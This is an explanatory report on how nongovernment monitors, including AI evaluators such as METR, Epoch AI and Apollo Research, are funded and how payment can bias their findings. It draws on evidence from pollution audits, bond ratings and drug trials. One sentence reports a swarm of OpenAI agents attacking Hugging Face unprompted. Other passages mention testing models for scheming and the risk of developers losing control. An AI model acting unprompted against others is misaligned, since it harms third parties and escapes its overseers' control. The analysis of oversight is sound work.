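# Funding, Incentives and Legitimacy of Nongovernment Monitors

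## What nongovernment monitors do and why their funding matters

A nongovernment monitor is a private organization or individual that observes governments or companies and publishes findings about them. Monitors include charities with paid staff, companies, university teams and individual hobbyists. The definition excludes government inspectors, who belong to the state, and private investigators, who report only to a client. Monitors have no guaranteed government budget, so they have to find their own funding, and readers have reason to ask whether the source of that money affected the findings.

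Many different people and groups monitor nuclear weapons programmes. In Defense One's *Today, Everyone’s a Nuclear Spy*, Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University who studies intelligence agencies, counted 17 major groups or players that track illicit nuclear activity. She describes academics, journalists, former weapons inspectors and a coin dealer in Tennessee, Jacob Bogle, who has made one of the most detailed maps of North Korea in his spare time. They work mainly from commercial satellite images, combined with social media posts, official photographs and 3-D models of buildings. Teams of experts using such material located North Korea's first two nuclear tests years before North Korea confirmed the sites, and worked out the function, size and capacity of Iran's secret facility at Natanz. Zegart told an interviewer, in Stanford FSI's *Surveilling the Future of American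 Intelligence*, that this was the biggest surprise of her research, because nuclear threats were the one field she would have expected only spy agencies to cover.

Other monitors count deaths in war. Airwars, a British nonprofit founded in 2014, collects and assesses claims that military action has harmed civilians. By December 2019 it was monitoring six conflicts and had recorded more than 51,000 deaths alleged by local sources, according to Airwars (2019). By then the US-led Coalition had admitted to more than 1,300 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, and Airwars says its findings led to most of those admissions.

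In artificial intelligence, nongovernment monitors usually watch frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Outside organisations that test these companies' models or examine their safety practices are called third-party evaluators. METR, a nonprofit, studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend, and says it ran evaluations for all the major AI developers in 2025. Epoch AI, another nonprofit, publishes data on the cost, energy use and capabilities of AI systems, and built FrontierMath, a well-known mathematics test for them.

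### Why outsiders looked like a remedy

The case for nongovernment monitors starts with the secrecy of intelligence agencies. Intelligence about nuclear threats is nearly always highly classified, and the more secret a document is, the fewer people read it. Zegart argues in her Defense One article that the agencies therefore risk reaching conclusions that no independent or competing view has tested. According to a review from NDU Press (2025), her book *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* adds that everybody has cognitive biases, but in an insular and secretive institution a biased assessment can come to be accepted as true without question.

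*Understanding Nuclear Threats* (Zegart, 2023), a briefing for the board that advises the US energy secretary, compares nongovernment monitors with government agencies. Agencies admit people through hiring rules and security clearances, whereas anyone anywhere can take up open-source analysis, which uses publicly available information. The outsiders come from a broader range of backgrounds, work faster, and serve the world instead of one nation. An agency reports mainly to the government that employs it, so an analyst whose conclusion embarrasses a minister may be denied promotion, a risk that a professor studying satellite images does not face.

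A 2015 case shows that nongovernment monitors can correct one another's claims, but also that they are not necessarily neutral. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group trying to derail the nuclear deal with Iran, announced that a company called Maritan was hiding a nuclear facility in the basement of its Tehran office. Jeffrey Lewis and a team at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies debunked the claim within a week. Satellite images showed no construction at the site in the relevant period and none of the ventilation or electrical equipment that enrichment requires. A 3-D model showed that the space was too small for the machinery. The group had presented a photograph of a lead door as proof of radioactive material, but the photograph came from a commercial Iranian website. Maritan in fact made secure documents such as identity cards.

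So the remedy works only if the outsiders don't face new pressures in place of the ones they escaped. Some pressures don't involve money. Ashdown (2022), in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, points out that an analyst who wants attention has an incentive to publish early and draw the more sensational conclusion, and that later corrections get less notice than the original claim. Bogle has his coin business and no funder to please, but he could still want readers. If a monitor has salaries to pay, the most obvious source of new pressure is whoever funds them.

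### Who pays

Four kinds of payer support monitors: donors, governments, customers and the monitored party itself. Many monitors draw on several of them at once.

Most of the groups described so far rely mainly on donors. Airwars' *Funding* lists charitable foundations such as the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the Open Society Foundations, along with academic grants and gifts from the public. METR also relies on donations from individuals and from foundations, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. Some funding for AI monitors comes from safety-focused donors, meaning people or foundations that give mainly to reduce severe risks from AI.

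Governments fund monitors through grants and contracts. The US State Department financed work by Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, which traced Ukrainian children whom Russia had deported. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, a regulator.

Customers buy a product or subscription, or commission research. Investment firms such as Bridgewater and Sequoia have engaged Epoch AI. This kind of income is hard to separate from promotion when the monitor also has something to sell. Ashdown cites research that found a meaningful share of cybersecurity firms' published threat reports is marketing.

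The last source of funding is the party being monitored, which chooses and pays its own monitor under a client-pays model. Epoch AI's *Funders* discloses engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including model evaluations and the development of FrontierMath, and confirms that large AI companies fund Epoch AI alongside its grants. Support can also be in kind, meaning help other than cash. METR has taken no money from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from them.

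Apollo Research shows how quickly these categories can overlap. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it had raised money from investors and would sell tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with companies at the frontier of developing or using them. Philanthropy would continue to fund part of its governance and research work. Apollo could therefore evaluate an AI company while also selling it a product, and Apollo's investors would have a stake in the sale.

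### Where money can enter a finding

Funding can influence a monitor's report in six ways that are more ordinary than the bribe or instruction suggested by the phrase "paid for the result". It can affect which question the monitor chooses, what method it uses, how it words the report, whether it publishes, whom it hires, and whether the organisation survives. Most of these influences begin long before anyone writes a conclusion.

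A monitor first chooses which questions to study, and this choice is the hardest for a reader to see. *Who Pays and Who Counts in Global Health?* (Molenaar, 2026) argues that global health statistics reflect the priorities of whoever pays for them, because somebody has to decide what to measure, by which method and how often. The overall picture can be lopsided even when every figure is correct. Epoch AI receives both earmarked grants and general support. In March 2026 the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave it $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, and other donors have earmarked sums for robotics and for AI models in biology. Most of Coefficient Giving's money for Epoch AI, however, is general support, which Epoch AI can spend on questions of its own. Earmarked grants show which projects found a funder, but they do not prove that the funder thought of the question, since a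 monitor may propose a project and then look for someone to finance it.

A monitor's methods depend on what it can afford or borrow. Anyone can use Google Earth, but serious satellite work often requires recent, frequent or specialised images. Ashdown notes that these may be prohibitively expensive and that access can depend on personal connections to the supplier. Similarly, METR receives free use of models, and an evaluator that had to pay for it might run fewer or smaller tests.

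A payer can change a report's wording if it has editorial control, meaning the final say over what the report concludes and whether it is published. It can change "we could not rule out a serious risk" to "we found no evidence of a serious risk" without altering any number. Before taking on a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable.

Even an honestly worded report can go unpublished. Epoch AI gives priority to work it can release, but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. If funders withhold unwelcome reports and release the rest, people who read only the published ones will get a distorted impression, even though each report is sound. Airwars addresses the opposite risk, that funders see more than the public does, by giving them no private information from its records of civilian harm.

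Monitors also need funding to hire qualified staff. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has explained that checking a company's safety arguments takes people who understand current research, and that METR must compete with AI companies for them. A monitor that turns down company money still has to compete with company salaries, so the donors who fund it help determine how many qualified critics there are.

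Survival is the most direct of the six. In March 2025 US senators wrote to the secretary of state about reports that the department had ended the Yale lab's contract, in a letter published by Senator Grassley's office (2025). Three months later the lab's director, Nathaniel Raymond, told CNN's Kylie Atwood that it had about two weeks of money left and would lay off its staff on 1 July. The lab was monitoring Russia when the US government stopped funding it. A funder can thus silence a monitor without disputing its findings or even caring about them. Dependence on one source makes this easier. Coefficient Giving has supplied about $47.8 million since June 2022, more than nine-tenths of the donations for which Epoch AI discloses a sum. That figure shows how much Epoch AI would lose if the relationship ended, but it is not evidence that anyone has distorted a finding.

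### Three pairs of terms

Such a tie is a conflict of interest because it could sway a monitor's judgement, whether or not it does. Funder bias is the stronger claim that findings differ systematically depending on who paid for the work. People arguing about either tend to conflate ideas that need separate evidence.

Funders can bias monitoring through selection or influence. A foundation that fears AI accidents is selecting when it gives a grant to researchers who already share that fear. It influences them if they withhold a reassuring result to keep the grant. With selection alone, the researchers are all sincere and would have written the same thing unpaid, but the public hears more from one side than it otherwise would. Guaranteeing the monitor editorial control protects against influence but not selection, for which the only real help is a variety of funders. Much of the dispute over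 AI evaluators that depend on safety-focused funding is about this difference.

A monitor is independent in fact if it is free from undue influence, and independent in appearance if it looks that way to a reasonable outsider. Epoch AI forecasts AI progress and keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. These holdings may never have affected what it published, but an outsider could fairly wonder about a forecaster that gains when AI shares rise. Appearance matters because readers can seldom observe whether a monitor is independent in fact. Airwars refuses money from belligerents it is actively monitoring, such as the United States and Britain, and readers can take that into account without knowing what its researchers think.

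Accountability means having to answer for errors to someone who can penalize them. Legitimacy is an audience's belief that a monitor has the right to judge and deserves a hearing. In 2011 a group of Georgetown University students and their professor had enough legitimacy to set off congressional hearings with their claim that China was hiding thousands of extra nuclear weapons in tunnels, though their work had no oversight like that of an intelligence agency. The claim was wrong, and Pentagon officials spent time rechecking estimates that were already right. Ashdown describes a general reversal in which an agency works in secret but has defined lines of accountability, while public analysts work largely in the open but it is unclear to whom they answer, or by what standards. Funding complicates this further because, without a regulator, the funder may be the only party able to penalize a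 monitor, and its reasons for doing so may have nothing to do with accuracy.

### Why the question became pressing for AI in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company admit embedded evaluators, third-party evaluators who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

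Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where supervisors from a public regulator sometimes sit among a bank's own employees. METR, the evaluator he named as an example, is a private nonprofit that the company invites in, so the law does not settle who pays for its work or what happens to it after an unwelcome report. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions include a ban on any payment that depends on the findings, and funding arrangements that leave evaluators confident of their income even if they reach unflattering conclusions about their hosts.

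## How to find out who pays a monitor

Finding out who pays a monitor means comparing several records, because no single document lists all its support. A funding page may name donors without amounts, a tax return gives amounts without names, and both can leave out free computing or office space. Epoch AI and METR publish enough to show how to make this comparison, as does Bellingcat, a Dutch foundation that uses publicly available material to investigate conflicts and wrongdoing.

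### The monitor's own funding page

Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more, with the month and almost always the amount. On 1 November 2026 the list included eight donors with stated amounts:

| Donor | Stated total | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% | 0.9136 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% | 0.0002 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% | 0.0001 |
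| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% | 0.0001 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% | under 0.0001 |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% | under 0.0001 |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% | under 0.0001 |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% | under 0.0001 |
| Total | $50,056,707 | 100% | 0.914 |

Nine grants from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, make up 96% of the total. The last column turns this dependence into a single number. Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market by squaring each firm's share and adding the squares, and the same sum works for donors:

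H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one donor's share of the total. A monitor with a single donor scores 1, and a monitor with eight donors who give equal amounts scores 1/8, or 0.125. Epoch AI scores about 0.91, which means that two dollars picked at random from the $50.1 million would have about a 91% chance of coming from the same donor.

A $22.7 million grant from October 2026 makes up 45% of the listed total, but Coefficient Giving's share would still be 92% without it. Epoch AI's list leaves out smaller gifts, the amount of a grant from Schmidt Sciences, and the prices of its paid work. These missing sums would have to total about $3.1 million to lower Coefficient Giving's share of the whole to 90%, and about $45.6 million to lower it to half. Since Epoch AI also says most of its funding comes from grants and donations, it is safe to conclude that it depends heavily on one donor.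 But it would be wrong to quote 96% as that donor's share of its income, because the figure covers only the listed sums.

METR names more than a dozen supporters on its website but gives no amounts, so readers cannot calculate an index from the list or tell whether one donor gave most of the money. The list is still worth reading in full because it includes the AI Security Institute, part of the British government, alongside foundations and individuals. METR therefore has a public funder in addition to its contract with the European AI Office. Some funding details may never appear on the website. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which METR applies to funding among other subjects.

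Monitors also revise their funding pages, so older statements are worth looking up. METR's *Why donate?* says METR cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. In *FYI*, an earlier fundraising appeal that seems to date from 2025, METR was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR may therefore have received such gifts before it changed the rule, but without dates and amounts an outsider can't tell whether it did, or how much. These gifts would not contradict METR's statement that it has taken no money from AI companies, because they would have come from employees rather than the companies themselves.

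### Accounts and tax filings

Accounts and tax returns show a monitor's total income and roughly what kind of income it was. Most American charities file an annual return called Form 990, and the news organisation ProPublica republishes the figures. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, the entry for METR under its full name, lists revenue of $13.64 million for 2024, with 99.7% from contributions and the rest from investments. Revenue from programme services, where fees for evaluations would normally appear, was zero. This fits METR's account of itself, and it is stronger evidence than a statement on a website because METR reported it to the tax authorities.

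The return does not establish who the contributors were. Form 990 counts both government grants and private gifts as contributions, and charities like METR can leave donors' names out of the public version. Returns also take a long time to appear. In August 2026, the latest year on ProPublica's page was still 2024. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 exactly equal that year's surplus, so the organisation that filed the return began the year with nothing, and any earlier funding for its work must be recorded in someone else's accounts.

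Transluce, another nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The companies themselves gave nothing. The employees' donations were all unrestricted, and on a tax return they look like anyone else's contributions. The 38% total includes only donors whom a developer employed when they gave, so it would exclude a gift from someone who had left the month before.

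Bellingcat's *Consolidated Annual Accounts 2024* (2025) lists many donors by name and amount. Income rose from €4.46 million in 2023 to €10.66 million in 2024, mostly because the StartSmall Foundation, which had given nothing in 2023, gave €4.80 million, or 45% of the total. A reader could easily miss this gift by looking only at the Dutch foundation's own accounts, which are in the same document and show an income of €3.97 million, because StartSmall's money went to Bellingcat's American subsidiary. Consolidated accounts are the better source because they combine a parent organisation with the bodies it controls.

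Thirteen anonymous grants brought in another €1.86 million, or 17%. Bellingcat also withholds the names of 17 other foundations and three company donors, which raises the unnamed share to about 28%. It says this is because Russia declared it an "undesirable organisation" in 2022, which exposes its donors to administrative or criminal action there. Bellingcat's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) had promised full disclosure of its funding streams, even though Russia had already labelled it a "foreign agent". A government that Bellingcat investigates made its funding harder to see, and the missing names are no sign that Bellingcat has something to hide.

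Readers cannot check whether an anonymous donor to Bellingcat has an interest in a particular investigation. Bellingcat and its auditors know who these donors are, and Bellingcat's *Fundraising and gift acceptance policy* (2025) bars anyone from commissioning or preventing an investigation in return for support. Outsiders have to trust that the donors are known and that the policy is followed.

Bellingcat publishes the size of its largest anonymous grants, so the concentration of its funding is easier to check than the identity of its donors. Its concentration index for 2024 would be about 0.22 if each of those grants came from a different donor, and about 0.29 if they all came from one. Both figures are far below Epoch AI's 0.91, but the comparison is rough because Bellingcat's index covers all income in one year, while Epoch AI's covers only listed donations over more than four years.

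### Funders' grant databases

Many foundations publish their grants, so a reader can check what a monitor reports about its funding against the foundation's records. These records often include a grant's purpose and duration, which monitors tend to leave out.

Epoch AI lists a grant of $4,132,488 from Coefficient Giving in April 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, a copy of the funder's own entry, lists a grant of the same amount but dates it to February 2025 and gives its term as two years. This is almost certainly the same grant. The ten-month difference does not affect the $50.1 million total, but it would affect an estimate of Epoch AI's income for a given year, as would counting the two-year grant as one year's income. The entry also places the grant in the funder's programme on potential risks from advanced AI, which is useful for thinking about selection because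 it shows what the funder hoped the work would serve.

A database can also identify the person behind a fund. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also invested in AI companies, as the source of the money for the fund's 2025 round. It lists the amount as $548,000 but marks $428,000 of that as matching pledge funding, which usually depends on how much other donors give, so METR may have received less than the full amount.

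Tallinn also appears under his own name on Epoch AI's list. If he also paid for the fund's grants to Epoch AI, two rows of the table represent one donor, but the index would still round to 0.91 with those rows combined.

Grant databases cover only funders who choose to publish, and wealthy individuals mostly don't. Copies of these databases, such as Longterm Wiki's, can also introduce errors. The site flags both of these entries as needing attention, so they are better used to find the original databases than as final evidence.

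### Paid work

Donor lists seldom include fees from customers. Epoch AI lists its collaborations and consultations separately, with dates and a short description of each. OpenAI appears three times, for developing the FrontierMath benchmark, for an audit of its data and for a tool to verify answers to open mathematical problems. Google DeepMind also appears three times. METR is listed because it worked with Epoch AI on a software engineering benchmark in 2025, a connection that matters when one group's findings are used to confirm the other's.

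Epoch AI gives no prices and may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. It says that it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and that any profits mainly subsidise its public research. Customers may therefore help pay for reports that have nothing to do with them, and readers of those reports have no reason to look for the customers' names in them.

A monitor's tax return gives part of the answer, because it reports programme service revenue as a total for all customers. METR reported zero for 2024, which suggests that payments under its European contract came later or that METR recorded them on another line. Public authorities often publish the contracts they award, so the value of this one may be easier to find in European public records.

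A donation in a monitor's accounts can closely resemble a fee. In 2024 Bellingcat gave 15 workshops and a guest lecture for one of its donors, in Latin America, Africa and the Caucasus. It received €177,425 and recorded it as a donation from a nonprofit instead of as workshop income. Its third-largest anonymous grant that year was also €177,425, so the two are presumably the same money, which would mean that one of Bellingcat's unnamed donors was also a customer. Paying for workshops is very different from buying an investigation, but a reader who saw only the category totals would have counted the payment as a gift.

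### In-kind support

Free goods and services are the easiest form of support to overlook because no money changes hands. American charities leave donated services and the free use of facilities out of the revenue they report on Form 990. METR's filing can therefore be accurate and still omit the large amounts of free model use that METR acknowledges on its website. METR uses this free access for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so it depends on the companies that provide it for more than the tests it runs on their models.

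Outsiders cannot easily put a price on what companies provide to METR. A very rough comparison is the $600,000 that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI for computing in July 2026, though Epoch AI and METR do different work. A bigger concern than the price is that METR could not buy access to a company's unreleased model elsewhere, and a donor could not replace it.

Bellingcat's accounts show how arbitrary the record can be. Salesforce, a software company, gave it ten used laptops, which it counted as about €7,000 of income. The satellite company Planet and more than a dozen providers of software, mapping and other tools gave it access to their services. Bellingcat names all these donors but leaves the services out of its income because it cannot estimate what they are worth. For a group that works from satellite images, access to Planet could easily matter more than the laptops.

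Office space is another form of in-kind support. When Anthropic admitted METR's embedded evaluators in October 2026, it gave the team of six equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded evaluators can hardly avoid this support, since they are meant to work where the employees do. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a disclosure by METR that it usually works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. METR may well pay full rent there, in which case the space is not in-kind support, but the disclosure still reveals a connection to AI companies that a list of donors would not.

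Monitors tend to disclose support such as free computing credits in their reports, not in their accounts. Transluce, for example, promises to disclose free computing credits in each piece of research that uses them. Readers can look for these disclosures in the methods section and footnotes of the report they are reading.

### Money that passes through intermediaries

The payer named on a gift is often different from the person who decided to give it. Three of the individual gifts on Epoch AI's list, worth $1.1 million together, came through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity that legally owns the money, while the donor recommends where it should go. Epoch AI names the donors, but the sponsoring charity's own records would list the charity as the payer. METR recommends that most donors give through every.org, a platform that passes gifts on in unrestricted batches. Unless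 METR also receives the names, its ban on gifts from AI company employees depends on those employees reading and obeying the notice.

Pooled funds create the same difficulty with much larger sums. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced in 2024 that the Audacious Project, a fund housed at the conference organisation TED, had raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR. That is more than METR's revenue for 2024, so at least part of it must count toward another year. The fund's backers include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, but METR does not say which of them paid for Canary. A reader can therefore conclude only that METR received money from a group that includes these donors.

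RAND is a good example of how far to follow a funding trail. RAND's *Canary* credits the Audacious Project with funding both partners, METR and RAND, and adds that RAND's discretionary research funds support related research. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* reports a gift of $10.5 million to RAND in October 2023, to be spent at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. Open Philanthropy's money could have reached METR through RAND, but there is no evidence that RAND passed any on. Neither METR nor RAND mentions such a payment in describing Canary, and RAND does not connect the discretionary funds it used with Open Philanthropy's gift.

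People, as well as money, can connect organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps both kinds of tie among AI companies, members of the AI Evaluator Forum and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does most good. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. METR's tax return for 2024, which names its officers, confirms that he was chief operating officer. Bak-Coleman calls the map incomplete and used AI extensively to make it, but links each connection to its source so that others can check it. Checking is important because a connection on such a map can represent either a grant of millions or a job that someone left years ago.

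### The monitor's own investments

A monitor's investments can give it a stake in what it studies. Epoch AI holds semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio, and argues that gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge for an organisation that expects its costs and workload to grow with AI. But Epoch AI does not list the companies or the amounts, so outsiders cannot judge whether the stake is large enough to matter or whether it includes a company that Epoch AI evaluates.

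Transluce, by contrast, holds no equity in AI developers and no other asset directly tied to their value. Its definition of direct equity exempts diversified funds, an exemption that is hard to avoid because the largest technology companies make up so much of any broad index. AI developers have begun to ask about equity too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists among its criteria that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR's tax return gives only the income from its investments, $36,120 in 2024, so a reader can learn very little about what they were.

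A monitor that owns no shares may employ people who do, and its accounts and tax return do not list their holdings. To learn about these, a reader has to rely on the monitor's conflict of interest policy and any disclosures in the report.

### Who pays across the field

Seeing whether a monitor's funding is unusual requires comparing it with other monitors' funding. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, provides a first comparison. It examines 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and how it was tested, and identifies who carried out each of the 519 evaluations cited in them and who funded that evaluator.

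Developers carried out 68% of the evaluations internally, or roughly 350, so the company that made the model paid for about two-thirds of the evidence in these documents. The outside evaluations came from a few organisations that recur across developers, and in some cases a developer funded an evaluator that was helping to assess it. The evaluators' money came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. Epoch AI's reliance on one donor is extreme, but its field has few funders.

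The 68% figure counts every evaluation equally, so it doesn't show how much a developer relied on each one when deciding to release a model. The map contains only what evaluators and funders disclose. Because it starts from the companies' own documents, it would also miss an outside test that a developer chose not to cite.

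## What happens when the monitored party or a customer pays

A company that pays for its own evaluation can reward leniency without asking for it or offering a bribe. The company chooses the evaluator and will tend to prefer one whose past reports were mild. It can rehire that evaluator if it likes the report and switch to another if it doesn't. Other companies hear which evaluators are easy to work with, so a reputation for leniency can draw clients away from stricter evaluators.

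Reputation among readers pushes the other way. A favourable report is worth little to a company if nobody believes it, so an evaluator caught shading its findings could lose all its clients at once. The strength of this pressure depends on how likely readers are to discover an error, and how soon. Leniency pays when

F > p × L ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ

Here F is the income that a harsh report would cost the evaluator, p is the chance that a lenient report is exposed, L is the loss from exposure, T is the number of years until exposure, and r is the yearly rate at which the evaluator discounts future losses. To take an invented example, suppose a harsh report would cost $2 million in future fees and exposure would cost $10 million. With a 50% chance of immediate exposure, the expected loss from leniency is $5 million, so the evaluator is financially better off being honest. With a 20% chance of exposure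 after five years and a discount rate of 10%, the expected loss is only about $1.2 million, so the evaluator is better off being lenient. This is why client payment is more worrying for a judgement about rare disasters than for a test that anyone can repeat the next day.

Evaluators may of course stay honest when leniency would pay better. Evidence from other fields shows how often they don't.

### An experiment that changed who paid

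The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

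The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. Each of the 233 got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool whatever the readings showed. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these re-checks earned more.

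Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported a plant as compliant in 29% of readings. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Plants under it then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions.

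This experiment separates influence on auditors from the selection of auditors unusually well. Plants under the old arrangement could choose lenient auditors, so a difference between the two groups might only have reflected which auditors worked in each. But nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both groups at the same time. These firms reported higher pollution at plants they had been assigned to than at plants that had hired them, by about as much as in the full sample. In the smaller set of readings that had a matching re-check, the within-firm estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive on its own.

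The researchers can't say which part of the package produced the results, which matters for proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common pool. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the timing of that change was not random. Duflo and colleagues argue that paying from a pool would achieve little if plants could still choose their auditors.

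Two differences limit how far the result applies to AI. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading within days, but nobody can quickly re-check a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its users, so a lenient AI evaluator is less likely to be caught. But the Gujarat regulator barely read the audits it received, while AI evaluators often publish under their own names for a critical audience. The 29% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often AI evaluators mislead. The finding that does apply to AI is that the same auditor can report differently depending on who chooses and pays it.

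### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974, so for about four years the two agencies rated the same bonds but charged different parties.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap as a natural experiment. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that would probably bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality, where an issuer had more to gain from a higher rating. In a 2011 summary of the study, which covered bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, Jiang and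 colleagues put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category. That increase lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, worth $51,000 a year in 1974.

This too looks like influence. The researchers followed S&P through a change in who paid it, and used Moody's ratings of the same bonds to rule out changes in the economy as the explanation. The change was not randomly assigned, so something else at S&P could have affected its ratings, but a general change of method would not obviously have favoured the bonds with the highest fees.

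*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that firms that had been with an agency for longer received better ratings than comparable firms but defaulted just as often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for those firms' bonds than the ratings alone would justify. These findings give a reason to doubt that S&P's higher ratings corrected earlier ones that were too strict.

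The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that issuer payment gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that better-rated securities defaulted less often even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. But ratings can rank bonds correctly and still be too generous to all of them. Such ratings would still help an investor choose between two bonds, but could mislead one who wants to know whether either is safe.

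Charging customers doesn't remove the problem if they also gain from a particular answer. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020, draft) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Financial rules make some investors hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so an investor seeking higher yields can benefit from an inflated rating. An agency's owners may also affect its ratings. After Moody's became a public company in 2000, two shareholders together held about 23.5% of it. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's ratings, compared with S&P's, were more favourable to companies in which those shareholders had invested.

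AI companies probably have more leverage over an evaluator than most bond issuers have over a rating agency. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so losing one client could cost an evaluator a large part of its income. A company that dislikes every available evaluator can also test its own models, and developers already run most of the evaluations in their system cards themselves.

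### When the sponsor also shapes the study

In medicine, the company that pays for a trial often also designs or runs it. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

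Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 independent studies found a product effective, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first finding and low for the second. They had too little data to draw a conclusion about harms.

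Sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), so poor technique does not explain the difference. However, their conclusions matched their own results less often. Sponsors can also gain an advantage through choices that the standard checks miss. For example, a company could run a well-run trial that compares its drug with a weak alternative.

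Unlike the studies of auditors and ratings, the review can't separate a funder's influence on results from its choice of which trials to fund. Companies may pay mainly for trials of products they have good reason to think will work, and such trials would often succeed whoever ran them. Lundh and colleagues nonetheless conclude that there is an industry bias. The size of the gap is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't show how far funding changed any particular finding.

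*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports the same tendency in more recent trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are an unusual sample, though, because striking successes attract citations.

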